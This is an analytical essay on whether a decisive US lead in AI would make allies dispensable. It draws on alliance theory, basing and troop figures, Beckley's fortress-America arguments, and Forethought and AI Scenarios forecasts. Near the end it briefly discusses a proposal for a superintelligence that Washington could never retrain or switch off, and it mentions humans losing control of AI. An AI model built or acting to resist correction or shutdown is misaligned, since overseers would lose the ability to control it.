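# Would a decisive American lead in AI reduce its need for allies?

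## What allies give the United States, and what they get

Treaties commit the United States to help defend several dozen other countries. Most of them belong to NATO, the North Atlantic alliance, which has 32 members. In Asia and the Pacific, Washington signed separate treaties after the Second World War with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand and Thailand. This is the "hub and spoke" system, in which each ally has a tie to Washington and mostly owes the other allies nothing, as Le-Thu (2026), in *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America*, describes it. The larger allies are middle powers: states with real economic or military weight, but without superpower forces or frontier AI models of their own. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.)

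Under these treaties the United States promises protection, and its allies supply troops, land for bases, industrial goods and intelligence. AI might supply some of the same things. Autonomous aircraft might do work that allied pilots do now, software might sift intercepted messages that allied analysts now read, and automated factories might make parts that the United States now buys abroad. With a large enough lead in AI, the country might get all of this at home and see less reason to offer protection in exchange. But the same lead might also make protection cheaper, which would be a reason to keep providing it.

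### The promise

A security guarantee is a promise to help defend another country if someone attacks it. In his chapter *Alliances in a unipolar world* (2012, in a volume edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth), Stephen Walt treats such a commitment as the essential element of any meaningful alliance.

The 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan is an example of such a promise. In Article 5, each country undertakes to meet the danger of an armed attack on either of them in territory that Japan administers, in accordance with its own constitution. That wording leaves Washington some room to decide what help to give. Japan takes on no duty to defend American territory, but Article 6 lets American forces use "facilities and areas in Japan", both for Japan's security and for peace in the wider region. Miyaoka, in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, reads the two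 articles together as an exchange of forces for bases.

A guarantee is mainly meant to prevent an attack on an ally by threatening to fight on its behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this extended deterrence. It is harder than deterring an attack on oneself, because the attacker may doubt that the protector would risk its own cities for someone else's. On 6 July 2026 China fired a long-range missile from a nuclear submarine into the South Pacific. Le-Thu saw the test as a reminder that Beijing can threaten American cities if Washington comes to an ally's aid.

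Besides money, protecting an ally takes forces and munitions that the United States then cannot use elsewhere, which is why Seoul was upset when Washington moved missile-defence interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East during the Iran war. It also risks drawing the United States into a war, perhaps a nuclear one, that it could have stayed out of.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder based his account of alliances on two fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Abandonment is an ally's fear that its protector will not defend it. Entrapment is the fear of being drawn by an ally into a war one would rather avoid. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. Firm support reassures an ally, but it may also make the ally more stubborn towards its enemies, and so more likely to start the war its protector fears.

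### Bases, troops, factories and intelligence

The easiest allied contribution to count is forward bases, which are military sites on foreign soil close to where planners expect fighting. In March 2026 about 174,400 American active-duty troops were abroad, including those in American territories such as Guam, according to USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* Japan hosted 54,900 of them, Germany 37,000 and South Korea 23,400. Together with Italy and the United Kingdom, these countries hosted nearly four-fifths of the total. The count excludes many people on temporary duty, which probably helps explain why The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe alone.

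The number of American bases overseas depends on what counts as a base. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, listed 563 overseas sites at the end of September 2025. In *U.S. Overseas Basing*, a briefing for Congress, Nicastro and Tilghman (2024) counted 128 bases in at least 51 countries. A single base can include several sites. They class 68 of the 128 as persistent, meaning that American forces have used the base for at least 15 years and control some of what happens there.

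These places let the United States keep troops, aircraft and ammunition near a possible war, so they do not have to cross an ocean in the first days of fighting. They provide drydocks and hangars for repairs, ground for training with local forces, and sites for radars and missile interceptors. Some also support wars in other regions. The American campaign against Iran, for example, has relied heavily on European bases and on permission to fly over allied territory.

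Hosts can withdraw that permission. Blankenship, Preble and colleagues note in *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?* that several NATO allies restricted the use of their bases during the Iran war. France expelled foreign commands in 1966, and the Philippines evicted American forces in 1992. Blankenship argues that access is most durable where the host wants the troops for its own safety, and less secure where it hosts them in exchange for aid or favours. The replacement cost of a base, meaning what it would cost the United States to supply the same contribution by other means, therefore matters even while the base stays open, because Washington would face that cost if the host refused access.

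Allied manpower is harder to value. The United States has 1.35 million people on active duty, and the European members of NATO together with Canada have roughly two million. Most of the allied troops exist to defend their own countries and would never deploy elsewhere with Americans, so the total overstates how many Washington could call on. The allies also pay about 41% of NATO's total defence spending, since the American share fell from 64% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

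However, neither figure measures how much the United States needs its allies. A Polish brigade matters to Washington to the extent that an American brigade would otherwise have to be there. Much of the value of allied troops is that they make the American guarantee to defend allies cheaper to honour, so they should be counted partly as a reduction in its cost. The pressure on Europe to spend more follows the same reasoning. NATO members have agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related investment by 2035, including 3.5% on core items such as troops and weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

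Allies also contribute through industry. NATO asks its members to spend at least a fifth of their defence budgets on new equipment, and in 2025 only Belgium, Albania and Estonia fell short. NATO (2025) estimated European and Canadian defence spending at $608 billion that year, which implies at least $120 billion for equipment. Part of that money buys American weapons, so the figure reflects demand more than factory capacity that the United States could draw on. Allied production has helped more directly. Australia test-fired its first domestically built guided rockets in April 2026, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are setting up new missile lines while the Iran war depletes American stockpiles.

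Allies' industrial contribution includes control of chokepoints as well as volume of production. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can halt the rest of the chain. Several chokepoints in making advanced chips, which AI runs on, are in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. An ally that holds one may matter more than an ally that makes ten times as many shells.

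Public figures are weakest for intelligence, because governments do not publish how much they share or how useful it was. The only firm figure is the number of partners. In the closest arrangement, the Five Eyes, the United States pools intercepted communications with four countries: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Other allies host radars that can detect what a radar on American soil cannot. The United States also supplies intelligence to its allies. Japan has bought American Tomahawk missiles and is building its own long-range missiles, and Le-Thu notes that both would still depend on American targeting data.

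### What the usual count leaves out

Allies also give political support. They vote with Washington in international bodies, and they can lend a war some legitimacy. Their cooperation matters most for economic sanctions, because a country that the United States cuts off can often buy the same goods from Germany or Japan unless they cut it off too. American governments have also rarely wanted to fight alone. *Transforming America's Alliances* (Krepinevich 2000) counts five major American wars in the twentieth century and notes that the United States fought all of them as part of a coalition.

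Markets are another benefit. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents statistical evidence that trade helps explain why a strong state would ally with a weak one that adds little to its security and might pull it into a war. Strong states have reason to shield their trading partners from interference, and more trade between a major and a minor power makes an alliance between them more likely to form and less likely to dissolve. If that is right, a drop in an ally's military usefulness removes only some of the reason for defending it.

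Another benefit is denial, which means keeping a place or resource out of a rival's hands. Nicastro and Tilghman cite talk of expanding the American presence in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea to prevent a Chinese naval base. The United States may care a great deal about who else uses a harbour even if it has little use for the harbour itself.

Snyder distinguishes between direct and indirect dependence on allies. In the Cold War the Europeans depended on the United States directly, for their defence. The United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power and could not do that if the Soviet Union absorbed Western Europe. Snyder thought that the stronger ally is generally less directly dependent and more indirectly dependent. Better robots do not replace what an ally contributes by staying out of a rival's control. That contribution shrinks only if the rival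 becomes less able to exploit the ally's territory, or if the territory stops mattering.

### How big a lead

People use the phrase "AI lead" for quite different situations. If the United States were ahead by months, its rivals would have comparable models before it had turned its advantage into ships, drones or factories, which take years to build. Some software could make a difference quickly, for example in intelligence analysis or cyber operations, but a harbour in Japan would be about as hard to replace as before.

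A lead of several years, by contrast, would leave time to design, test and mass-produce autonomous weapons and train people to use them, which could make some allied contributions much cheaper to replace. But the rival would still have its existing army and nuclear weapons, so defending an ally next door to it would still be dangerous.

A decisive lead goes further than either. It is an AI advantage so large and lasting that no rival could resist the leader militarily or catch up economically. The leader might then do without most allied help, but protecting other countries would also be much less risky, because no attacker could expect to succeed.

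The length of an AI lead matters as well as its size. If a substitute for an allied base takes five years to build and the lead lasts three, the rival will have caught up before the substitute is ready. Miyaoka suggests that American bases in Japan have shrunk so little partly because Washington worries that a base, once given up, would be hard to get back. For the same reason, a government unsure how long its lead would last might keep bases it did not strictly need.

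### Needing, valuing and keeping

Arguments about alliances often confuse needing an ally, valuing it and choosing to keep it. The United States needs an ally to the extent that it would be worse off without the ally's contribution, even after using the best substitute. An ally's value is its military contribution, plus trade, political support and the benefit of denying the ally to rivals, minus the cost of protecting it. The United States could therefore value an ally it did not need, or need one whose protection cost more than its help was worth. Policymakers also face political constraints, so their choice to keep an ally need not follow from either need or value.

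The 2026 dispute over American troops in Europe shows that the three can diverge. President Trump repeatedly attacked European governments for not helping in the war against Iran, and they feared he would withdraw as many as 25,000 troops. By mid-November they expected a cut of about 5,000. People familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Washington looked favourably on higher European defence spending and that Pentagon leaders had realised how much they relied on forces in Europe to project power into the Middle East. That reliance is a form of need, and it weighed in the allies' favour even while Trump was berating them.

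Congress also passed a law in 2025 that restricts the Pentagon's ability to cut its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. So even if AI sharply reduced the need for an ally, policy might change late, or in some way other than withdrawal.

### Who bargains harder

Snyder argues that the partner with less to lose if an alliance ends can ask for more. He calls this comparison between partners the "balance of dependence". His example is France before the First World War, which wanted closer ties with both Russia and Britain. France depended more on Russia than Russia did on France, so it tightened that alliance by increasing its own commitment. With Britain, the balance was in France's favour, and France obtained a firmer British commitment instead.

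Snyder adds that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more leverage over an ally, because an ally unsure of support has to work to keep it. But leverage over an adversary requires a firm and explicit commitment. A protector that keeps its allies guessing to get more out of them may also lead an attacker to misjudge whether it would defend them.

In James Morrow's 1991 model of alliances, as Miyaoka summarises it, security is a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it wants to keep, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue changes it wants. In a symmetric alliance, both partners gain security by pooling their strength. In an asymmetric alliance, the weak side gives up autonomy in exchange for security, for example by accepting foreign bases or giving the strong side some control over its policies. Morrow tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. *With or without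 you* (2025) starts from the same exchange of autonomy for security, and adds that junior partners also try to limit how far they depend on their protector.

Morrow expected asymmetric alliances to outlast symmetric ones. A weak state that offers land, such as a harbour, offers much the same thing whether its own army grows or shrinks, so changes in its strength do not upset the deal. AI instead improves the strong state's alternatives to the harbour, which the weak state neither causes nor can prevent. Morrow also predicted that an ally whose military capabilities are growing will demand more autonomy from its partner. On that logic, an American lead in AI would first lead the United States to demand stiffer terms from its allies, and only later, if at all, to a broken treaty.

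Miyaoka thinks the model is too narrow for American alliances since 1945. A Senate resolution of 1948 required allies to practise "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", so Washington has expected its junior partners to contribute to security as well as give up some autonomy. Japan also did not regain freedom of action by contributing more. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and its defence cooperation has widened in scope several times. Yet the area of American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and since 1978 Japan has paid part of the cost of the American troops stationed there.

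One of his explanations is that the bases serve Japan too, as a "tripwire" that would bring the United States into a war automatically. A host that wants the troops there gives up less than it seems to by hosting them. But its threats to close the base are also weaker, because closing it would make the host less safe.

### A worked example

As an illustration in invented units, suppose that replacing an ally's base by other means would cost the United States 10, and that protecting the ally costs 6. If the ally provides only the base, the alliance is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the United States. The table shows how this value responds when AI changes one or both costs.

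| Situation | Cost of replacing the base | Cost of protecting the ally | Value of the alliance to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| AI makes the base easier to replace | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| AI also makes protection cheaper | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI makes only protection cheaper | 10 | 3 | 7 |

In the second row the alliance loses 2, and a government that looked only at this account would end it. People who expect AI to make allies dispensable usually have something like this row in mind, which assumes that AI can replace a base without helping to defend the host country. That would be odd, since many of the same drones, sensors and missile defences would serve both purposes. In the third row protection also gets cheaper, so the alliance is worth 1 again and Washington has a reason to keep it.

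The ally's bargaining position has still worsened. Washington would give no more for the base, including protection, than a replacement would cost, and that cost has dropped from 10 to 4. Before AI, the ally could have asked for favours worth up to 4 on top of its protection, such as rent or better trade terms, before Washington would do better to leave. Now it can ask for only 1. The ally needs protection as much as before, so in Snyder's terms the balance of dependence has moved in Washington's favour. An ally can keep its treaty and its American garrison but have to give more in return, or have less say in how Washington uses the troops.

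Counting benefits other than the base changes the result. Suppose that trade with the ally and keeping its ports from a rival are together worth 3 to the United States. Then even the second row comes to 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, and the alliance is worth keeping though the cost of protection hasn't fallen. The cost of protection is the least certain entry, because most of it is the risk of a war, which AI could raise or lower.

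The last row applies to contributions that AI cannot easily reproduce, perhaps because they depend on the ally's location. The base still costs 10 to replace, but the cost of protection has fallen to 3, so the alliance is worth 7, more than it was before AI.

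## The case that allies would become dispensable

The view that a decisive AI lead would let the United States do without its allies rests on three premises: Washington protects other countries because they are useful to it, AI and robots can do what those countries do for it, and the same lead weakens the rivals that the alliances exist to hold back. If all three are true, Washington will offer less and less in return for allied help, and may eventually offer nothing.

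Political scientist Michael Beckley argued along these lines in *Rogue Superpower* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. His case is based on ordinary automation and ageing populations, so it does not depend on AI becoming extraordinarily capable. Later writers who expect such AI draw a harsher conclusion from much the same premises.

### Alliances built for one threat

Beckley starts with the period before 1945, when by his count the United States signed only one alliance, with France during the Revolutionary War. By the 1880s it was the richest country in the world, with the largest consumer market and the highest output of manufactured goods and energy. No major power threatened it, so allies had little to add.

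The Soviet Union changed that. In the early 1950s Moscow had twice the military power of continental Western Europe, and communist governments ruled over 35% of the world's industrial resources. The United States needed strong partners to contain the communist bloc, and it offered them security guarantees and access to American markets in return.

If the alliances existed to contain the Soviet Union, they should have loosened when it fell. Public enthusiasm did fade. Beckley cites surveys in which more than 60% of Americans want their country simply to look after itself, and about half oppose sending troops to defend an ally under attack. But NATO kept admitting members. Beckley attributes the whole period to the Cold War's "immediate afterglow", a strained description of three decades. Even when a country needs its allies less, its policy evidently takes a long time to change, if it changes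 at all.

The theory behind the premise comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state can answer a rival by building up its own strength or by gathering allies. Waltz thought the first more dependable because no authority above states enforces their promises, so an ally may desert or act slowly. Smaller states often can't build enough strength alone, but a superpower can. Waltz observed that the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union did not shift when France left NATO's military command in 1966.

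Waltz also explained why Washington defended countries whose armies it hardly needed. With only two superpowers, each tended to treat any loss as the other's gain, so each had a stake almost everywhere. A decisive lead would weaken that motive too, because a rival that could not resist the United States militarily or catch up economically could do little with an extra harbour or province.

### Drones for armies, robots for suppliers

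Beckley expected American firms to replace global supply chains with highly automated plants at home, each handling every stage of production. Call centres were already returning. He thought machines could take over nearly half of existing jobs by the 2030s, and he counted almost five times as many AI companies and experts in the United States as in China. The forecast and the count both date from 2020, and neither measures which country has the better models now.

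On the military side, Beckley proposed placing armed drones and missile launchers near likely battlefields before any crisis, where they would work like a minefield. China would have to seize and hold Taiwan to achieve its aims, and Russia would have to do the same in the Baltic states, while the United States only has to stop them. Denying territory is easier than taking it, and large numbers of cheap machines are well suited to denying it. Beckley calculated that for the price of one aircraft carrier, the United States could buy 6,500 XQ-58A drones, a type of uncrewed stealth jet, or 8,500 cruise missiles that can circle while they wait for a target.

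The comparison is slightly too favorable to the drones, because a carrier brings its own runway, fuel, mechanics and communications, while 6,500 drones need someone to provide all of those somewhere within range.

In *The Age of American Unilateralism* (2025), Beckley added long-range bombers, submarines, cyberweapons and precision missiles to the list of substitutes. He described an American military already shifting from protecting allies to punishing enemies. It would launch strikes from American territory, lay belts of drones and mines near adversaries' borders, and send small units on raids that end before they take casualties. Large fixed bases lose value because the alternatives improve and because the same technologies in enemy hands make the bases more vulnerable.

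He paired this "fortress military" with a "fortress economy". Exports make up 11% of American GDP, compared with a world average of 30%, and a third of them go to Canada and Mexico. Losing its overseas customers would therefore hurt the United States less than it would hurt most other large economies.

Waltz's point about dependability strengthens the case. A drone on an American ship needs no host's permission, whereas several NATO governments restricted the use of their bases during the Iran war. Washington might therefore think a substitute worthwhile even if it cost more than the allied base, because nobody could withhold the substitute in the middle of a war.

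Some people who make this case expect AI powerful enough to replace nearly everything allies provide. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers the strongest leverage some allies have, which is their place in the supply chain for AI chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it. But the paper forecasts that superpowers would probably build their own supply chains "in a handful of years", which would make that leverage temporary.

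The research group Forethought went furthest, in a 2026 essay on how middle powers might keep some influence. The essay supposes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost any task, and that American output could then reach, for example, 99% of world GDP. The American share is now about 26%. If every other economy stood still, the American economy would have to grow about 280-fold to reach 99%, which would take about 190 years at 3% a year. Doing so within a few decades would require robots to build the factories that make more robots, so that human labour no longer limited growth.

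In such a world, the allied contributions counted in the previous section, such as two million soldiers or $120 billion a year of equipment spending, would be tiny beside American production. Forethought itself allows that the outcome could be milder. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of the value it creates, and rival AI firms might bid each other's prices down. Much of the gain would then go to whoever owns the factories, expert knowledge and established brands that AI has to work with, and most of those are outside the United States.

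### Rivals that fall behind

In 2020 Beckley expected ageing to be a major cause of decline among America's rivals. He forecast that over the following fifty years China would lose 225 million people aged 20 to 49, or 36% of the total. Russia would lose 23% of that age group, and the United States would gain 10%. By 2050 spending on pensions and medical care for the elderly would nearly triple as a share of GDP in China and rise by almost half in Russia. Soldiers would also become more expensive. Personnel already took 46% of Russia's military budget, compared with 25% of America's, which left Russia less to spend on new weapons. Beckley thought that both governments would have to choose between weapons and pensions and that, judging by history, they would probably choose pensions to avoid unrest.

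Allies were ageing too. Japan would lose 42% of its people aged 20 to 49, a larger share than China would, and Germany would lose 17%. In Beckley's argument, this also supports the conclusion, because the United States would have less to gain from its allies as well as less to fear from its rivals.

Five years later he reported that the rivals had chosen to spend on weapons. Russia was spending 8% of its GDP on defence and replacing 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers a month. China was carrying out what he called the largest peacetime military buildup since Nazi Germany's, despite its shrinking workforce. His new explanation was that struggling autocrats turn to the army to protect their regimes. The democracies behaved roughly as he had forecast, with ageing voters preferring social spending and governments rearming slowly. So ageing had made the allies weaker without making the rivals less dangerous,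 which removes one of the original reasons to think Washington could relax.

An AI lead would weaken rivals for reasons unrelated to demography. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that AI will eventually do most of the work of improving AI. Whoever has the best system would then improve fastest and pull further ahead until nobody could resist them.

That conclusion needs more than automated research. If two countries' AI systems both double in capability every six months and one country is six months ahead, its systems will be twice as capable as the other's both this year and in ten years. The ratio grows only if the better system also shortens its own doubling time and the other country cannot close the gap by copying. Developers of open models have stayed about four months behind the frontier by studying what the best systems can do and training on their outputs. Anton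 Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on AI and middle powers, expects copying to become harder and this gap to grow as companies restrict access to their best systems.

Leicht also concedes that a few months may not matter much at first. If an American firm discovers a new material a few months before a European firm does, but both need two years to get a factory running, the head start is small. It becomes large once factories are automated too, because each round of building and testing then informs the next, and a firm that stays a few months ahead always has the better product to learn from.

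AI Scenarios argues that a rival superpower that can see it is about to lose for good has reason to attack the leader's AI programme while it still can. The paper treats such a war as one of three likely results of an unrestrained race, along with one superpower dominating the world and humans losing control of the AI. Alliances would become dispensable only if one superpower wins and keeps control, so the view depends on a path that its own proponents regard as very dangerous. They also say that the outcome becomes much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research.

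### What Washington would still pay for

Writing in 2009 about the United States after the Cold War, Stephen Walt argued that a state far stronger than the rest has more freedom of action and depends less on allied support. It can rely on temporary "coalitions of the willing", groups of countries that join for a single operation, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also prefers to deal with allies one at a time because a group is harder to dominate, which is why weaker states prefer to deal with it as a group.

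Allies lose leverage in the unipolar world Walt describes because they have no other superpower to turn to. In the Cold War, a government could hint that it might move closer to Moscow, and Washington would have to take notice. This suggests that a decisive AI lead would reduce allies' influence even if they remained as useful as before.

But Walt did not expect alliances to disappear. Weak states would still want the dominant state's help against their neighbours, medium powers might ally with each other to depend on it less, and arguments over who pays would continue. His theory gives more support to the view that alliances would become cheaper and looser than to the view that they would end.

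Beckley predicted that many alliances would survive on paper as "dead letters" and that Washington would keep only a short list of regular partners. Other countries would each bargain with Washington for protection and market access. He noted that President Trump had already mused about charging host countries the full cost of American troops plus 50%.

In June 2026, Leicht warned about what could happen to countries with nothing to bargain with. Europeans might do well in absolute terms, with better and cheaper goods than they have now. But if the economic gap became wide enough, they could not meaningfully refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases, and Leicht doubts they would still be sovereign in any sense that matters. He advises owning something that stays scarce when intelligence is abundant, such as chipmaking equipment or advanced factories. His fallback is an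 allied frontier model, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion.

In Leicht's scenario, unlike Beckley's, the United States may want a Danish or Japanese site as much as ever, but it no longer needs the host's agreement, so it has no reason to offer protection in return. An ally could therefore become dispensable, in the sense of losing its bargaining position, while its territory kept all its value.

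This could happen without superintelligence. AI Scenarios considers a world in which AI progress levels off, and still expects middle powers to lose. The leading AI companies are based in the superpowers. If those companies automate large parts of the Dutch or Korean economy, the profits and the ability to switch the service off will be in foreign hands, and the middle power will have less to offer and more to fear in any negotiation. This argument assumes less than the other AI arguments here, because it requires only that foreign systems be widely adopted, not that anyone win a race.

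This argument assumes that rivals will weaken, but a weaker rival also makes allies easier to defend, which gives the United States less reason to drop them. A proponent can answer that American protection would also be worth less to the allies. A government that no longer fears China will not give up a harbour to keep an American garrison. The alliance could then end without a quarrel because neither side would still have a reason to maintain it.

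### Promises made before the race is over

Forethought's essay argues that Washington needs its allies most while the contest with China is open. At that stage it wants their chips, bases and diplomatic support, and it is unclear which country would develop superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that followed. Once the United States has won, it may be able to dominate without them. Allies' leverage therefore shrinks the longer they wait to use it.

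That creates what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break its promise. In the invented units from the previous section, suppose that during the race an ally's help is worth 12 to Washington and the burden of protecting the ally is 6. Washington gains 6 from the deal, which it secures by promising permanent protection. After the race, the ally's help is worth only 1 and the burden of protection has fallen to 2.

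| Stage | Value of the ally's help | Cost of protecting it | Washington's gain from keeping its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race still open | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Race won | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The cost of protection fell to a third, but the value of the help fell to a twelfth, so a promise that was easy to make has become a small burden. Washington would keep it only if breaking it harmed the United States by more than 1 in some other way, such as by damaging its reputation. Concern for reputation is normally a large part of why states keep such promises, because a state that abandons one ally finds it harder to recruit another. But a country with a decisive lead may not need another ally, and the governments that distrust it have no other protector to turn to.

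An ally that expects to become dispensable will put less trust in American promises and will want something in return while its help still matters. It could ask for things that are hard to take back, such as technology, factories or data centres on its own soil. Forethought suggests that allies supply chips in exchange for lasting access to the best American models, but worries that Washington would cancel the arrangement as soon as it had superintelligence. To guard against this, it proposes kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington cut them off.

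Another proposal is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush middle powers. On Forethought's optimistic reading, the United States gives up very little, because it can still get as rich as it likes and has little desire to conquer Britain or Japan. On its pessimistic reading, the restraint binds only if Washington can never undo it, whether by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one or using military force. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, and outsiders could not easily verify that this had happened. That such a drastic solution is proposed at all suggests the commitment problem is large.

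AI Scenarios calls the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The bet succeeds only if the patron wins the race, avoids a great-power war, keeps control of its AI and then respects the middle power's sovereignty. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, a made-up and fairly generous figure, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The first three also matter to the patron, but the fourth depends entirely on its goodwill, because by then the middle power would have no recourse. A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, therefore recommends a binding agreement among the middle powers themselves, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate.

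The timing claim is more persuasive about incentives than about dates, because it assumes that Washington would recognise the end of the race. A government unsure whether its lead will last has reason to keep its allies content and hold on to spare bases. And if a losing rival is most tempted to strike just before the lead becomes decisive, American need for allied radars and bases could peak very late. Allies would then lose their leverage quickly, but they would have longer to use it than Forethought's warning implies.

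### The weakest premise

Beckley predicted that the United States would turn away from its allies, but he did not recommend it. In 2020 he warned that losing the postwar order would make the world more dangerous. He hoped that later governments would steer nationalist feeling towards cooperation, for example in a coalition of democracies that would jointly sanction foreign powers for interfering in elections. In his 2025 article he repeats that technology makes it tempting to act alone, but notes that the United States has only two major bases within 500 miles of Taiwan, both targeted by Chinese missiles. He adds that it would run out of ammunition within weeks in a major war, and that rebuilding its defence industry could take years. He wants a tighter bloc in which front-line countries such as Poland and South Korea hold off an invasion with short-range weapons, allies such as Japan and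 Germany support them from behind, and the United States provides intelligence, transport, nuclear deterrence and heavy strikes. Beckley (2025), in *A Free World That Works*, argues that American protection should be "earned, not owed", and that countries that deny base access or miss spending targets should risk losing it.

His list of shortages describes the United States without a decisive AI lead, and someone who expects such a lead can reply that automated factories would replenish its munitions. The argument then depends on the premise that AI and robots can do what allies do. The premise about rivals needs little defence, since a decisive lead by definition leaves them unable to resist. History partly supports the premise that alliances depend on usefulness. But a decisive lead does not by definition mean that the United States could do an ally's job from somewhere else.

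Beckley's own plan for a drone minefield would be difficult to carry out without allies. He would place the drones near the Taiwan Strait and the Baltic coast before a war begins, and most of the suitable land there belongs to Japan, the Philippines, Poland, the Baltic states and Taiwan. In 2020 he suggested replacing vulnerable bases on allied territory with scattered networks of launchers and drones. That would take many American soldiers out of danger, but the launchers would still need sites. The United States could instead put them on ships, submarines or its own islands, at a cost that depends on range, payload and how many it can build before its lead ends.

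## The case that the United States would still need its allies

Most people who argue that the United States would still need its allies are responding to President Trump, who treats alliances as a burden, rather than writing about AI. They think he underrates how much American strength depends on other countries' cooperation. They argue that allies help build the technological lead, that going alone would cost more than it seems to, and that allies Washington discards will arm themselves or deal with someone else.

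These writers mostly assume that China will stay strong. A decisive AI lead would make that assumption false, and some of their arguments depend on it much more than others.

### Allies as co-producers

In *Why the United States Needs Europe in Order to Win the Technology Race*, Riccardo Bosticco (2026), who researches economic security at the Free University of Brussels, describes Europe as "both a vast market and a coproducer of U.S. technology". He wants Washington to offer allies a stake in new technology instead of exploiting their dependence on it.

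Advanced chipmaking still depends on machines, lenses and lasers from European firms, and co-production extends well beyond chips. Ericsson and Nokia are main suppliers of America's 5G networks, and American cars and factory equipment contain German and Franco-Italian electronics, according to 商傳媒's *美國欲贏科技競賽 專家：需歐洲盟友共築生態系* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the CSIS analysis. American chipmakers also take part in joint research programmes at Imec, a Belgian research centre, and CEPA's *Europe Doubles Down on Semiconductor Strengths* puts those programmes at 75% of Imec's budget. American companies presumably pay to work there because doing the same research alone would be slower or more expensive.

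Europe also matters as a customer. Trade between the United States and the EU came to about $2 trillion in 2025, and American companies held more than 80% of Europe's cloud computing market, against 15% for European providers. Those customers help pay for frontier AI, which is expensive. But many Europeans dislike that American surveillance laws can reach data on American companies' servers, and the EU is preparing laws on cloud computing, AI and chips to reduce its dependence. Bosticco warns that a government that exploits its customers' dependence may lose access to the market.

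Washington seems to accept part of this. *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, from the German Marshall Fund, argues that the administration knows it needs allies in technology, even while it threatens countries that regulate American firms. The paper cites as evidence American technology deals with Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chains.

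The obvious reply is that these arguments concern getting ahead, not what the United States would need afterward. CEPA's *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead* states that "The US cannot win this race alone", and its evidence is that the race is close, with China leading in 57 of 64 critical technology categories. Even a modest contribution from allies could therefore decide the result. Once the United States has won, that contribution would matter much less, and automated American factories may be able to make the parts now made in Europe.

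So Bosticco's argument is about timing. If a Dutch or German company could end an American lead by withholding its machines, that lead would not yet be decisive, because a rival could catch up while American chipmaking stalled. But the United States could still depend on those machines after its AI becomes overwhelmingly better than anyone else's. Suppose, to use invented dates, that American AI reaches that point in 2030 and American factories cannot match the European machines until 2036. For six years Europe could still slow the United States down, and could demand a lot in return for not doing so.

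What Europe asks for in those years matters more than how much it asks for. Bosticco recommends joint investment, more open procurement and long-term commitments. Washington would find joint investment the hardest of these to withdraw. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* quotes him advising Europeans to build on the areas where others already cannot do without them, because full technological sovereignty would be too costly.

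The market half of his argument, unlike the other half, would still apply after an American win, because American companies would still want customers. But it is a weaker argument for alliances. The United States sells to many countries that it has never promised to defend, and a customer with no comparable supplier has little leverage.

### The price of going alone

Kori Schake, who directs foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute and served on George W. Bush's National Security Council, thinks the administration is wrong to believe that other countries must give in to American demands and that the United States could stay predominant without its allies even if they found alternatives. Schake (2025) calls this approach "solipsism masquerading as strategy" in *Dispensable Nation*.

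She argues that the American order cost little to run because other countries mostly followed its rules without being forced to. That saving doesn't appear in any budget, so it is easy to overlook. The Pentagon needs ports in Belgium and Germany to send a large force to the Middle East, and it needed Pakistan's permission to use its airspace for strikes in Afghanistan. She writes that many more Americans would have died in Iraq and Afghanistan without Ramstein Air Base and the Landstuhl military hospital in Germany.

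Other items on her list don't involve bases. The United States has had harsh sanctions on Iran since 1979, but in her account they brought Tehran to nuclear talks only after China, Russia and the Europeans joined. American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China fail unless Japan and the Netherlands enforce them too. Foreign investors lend to the American government cheaply because they regard the dollar as safe, and the national debt would cost more to service if they lost that confidence. Intelligence partners share secrets only if they trust Washington to keep them. In 2017, according to a New York Times report that Schake cites, Trump discussed with Russian officials a terrorist plot that the United States had learned about from Israel.

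In *America vs. the World*, the historian Robert Kagan (2026) argues that after 1945 America's allies bet that the United States would defend them and would not use its strength to enrich itself at their expense. In return, Americans got open access to overseas resources, markets and bases. If this bargain ends, he argues, Americans will have to compete with other great powers for that access, which will take "more military spending, not less". He cites the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong, who thought alliances were the most important gap between the United States and China, because China could build up military and economic power by itself.

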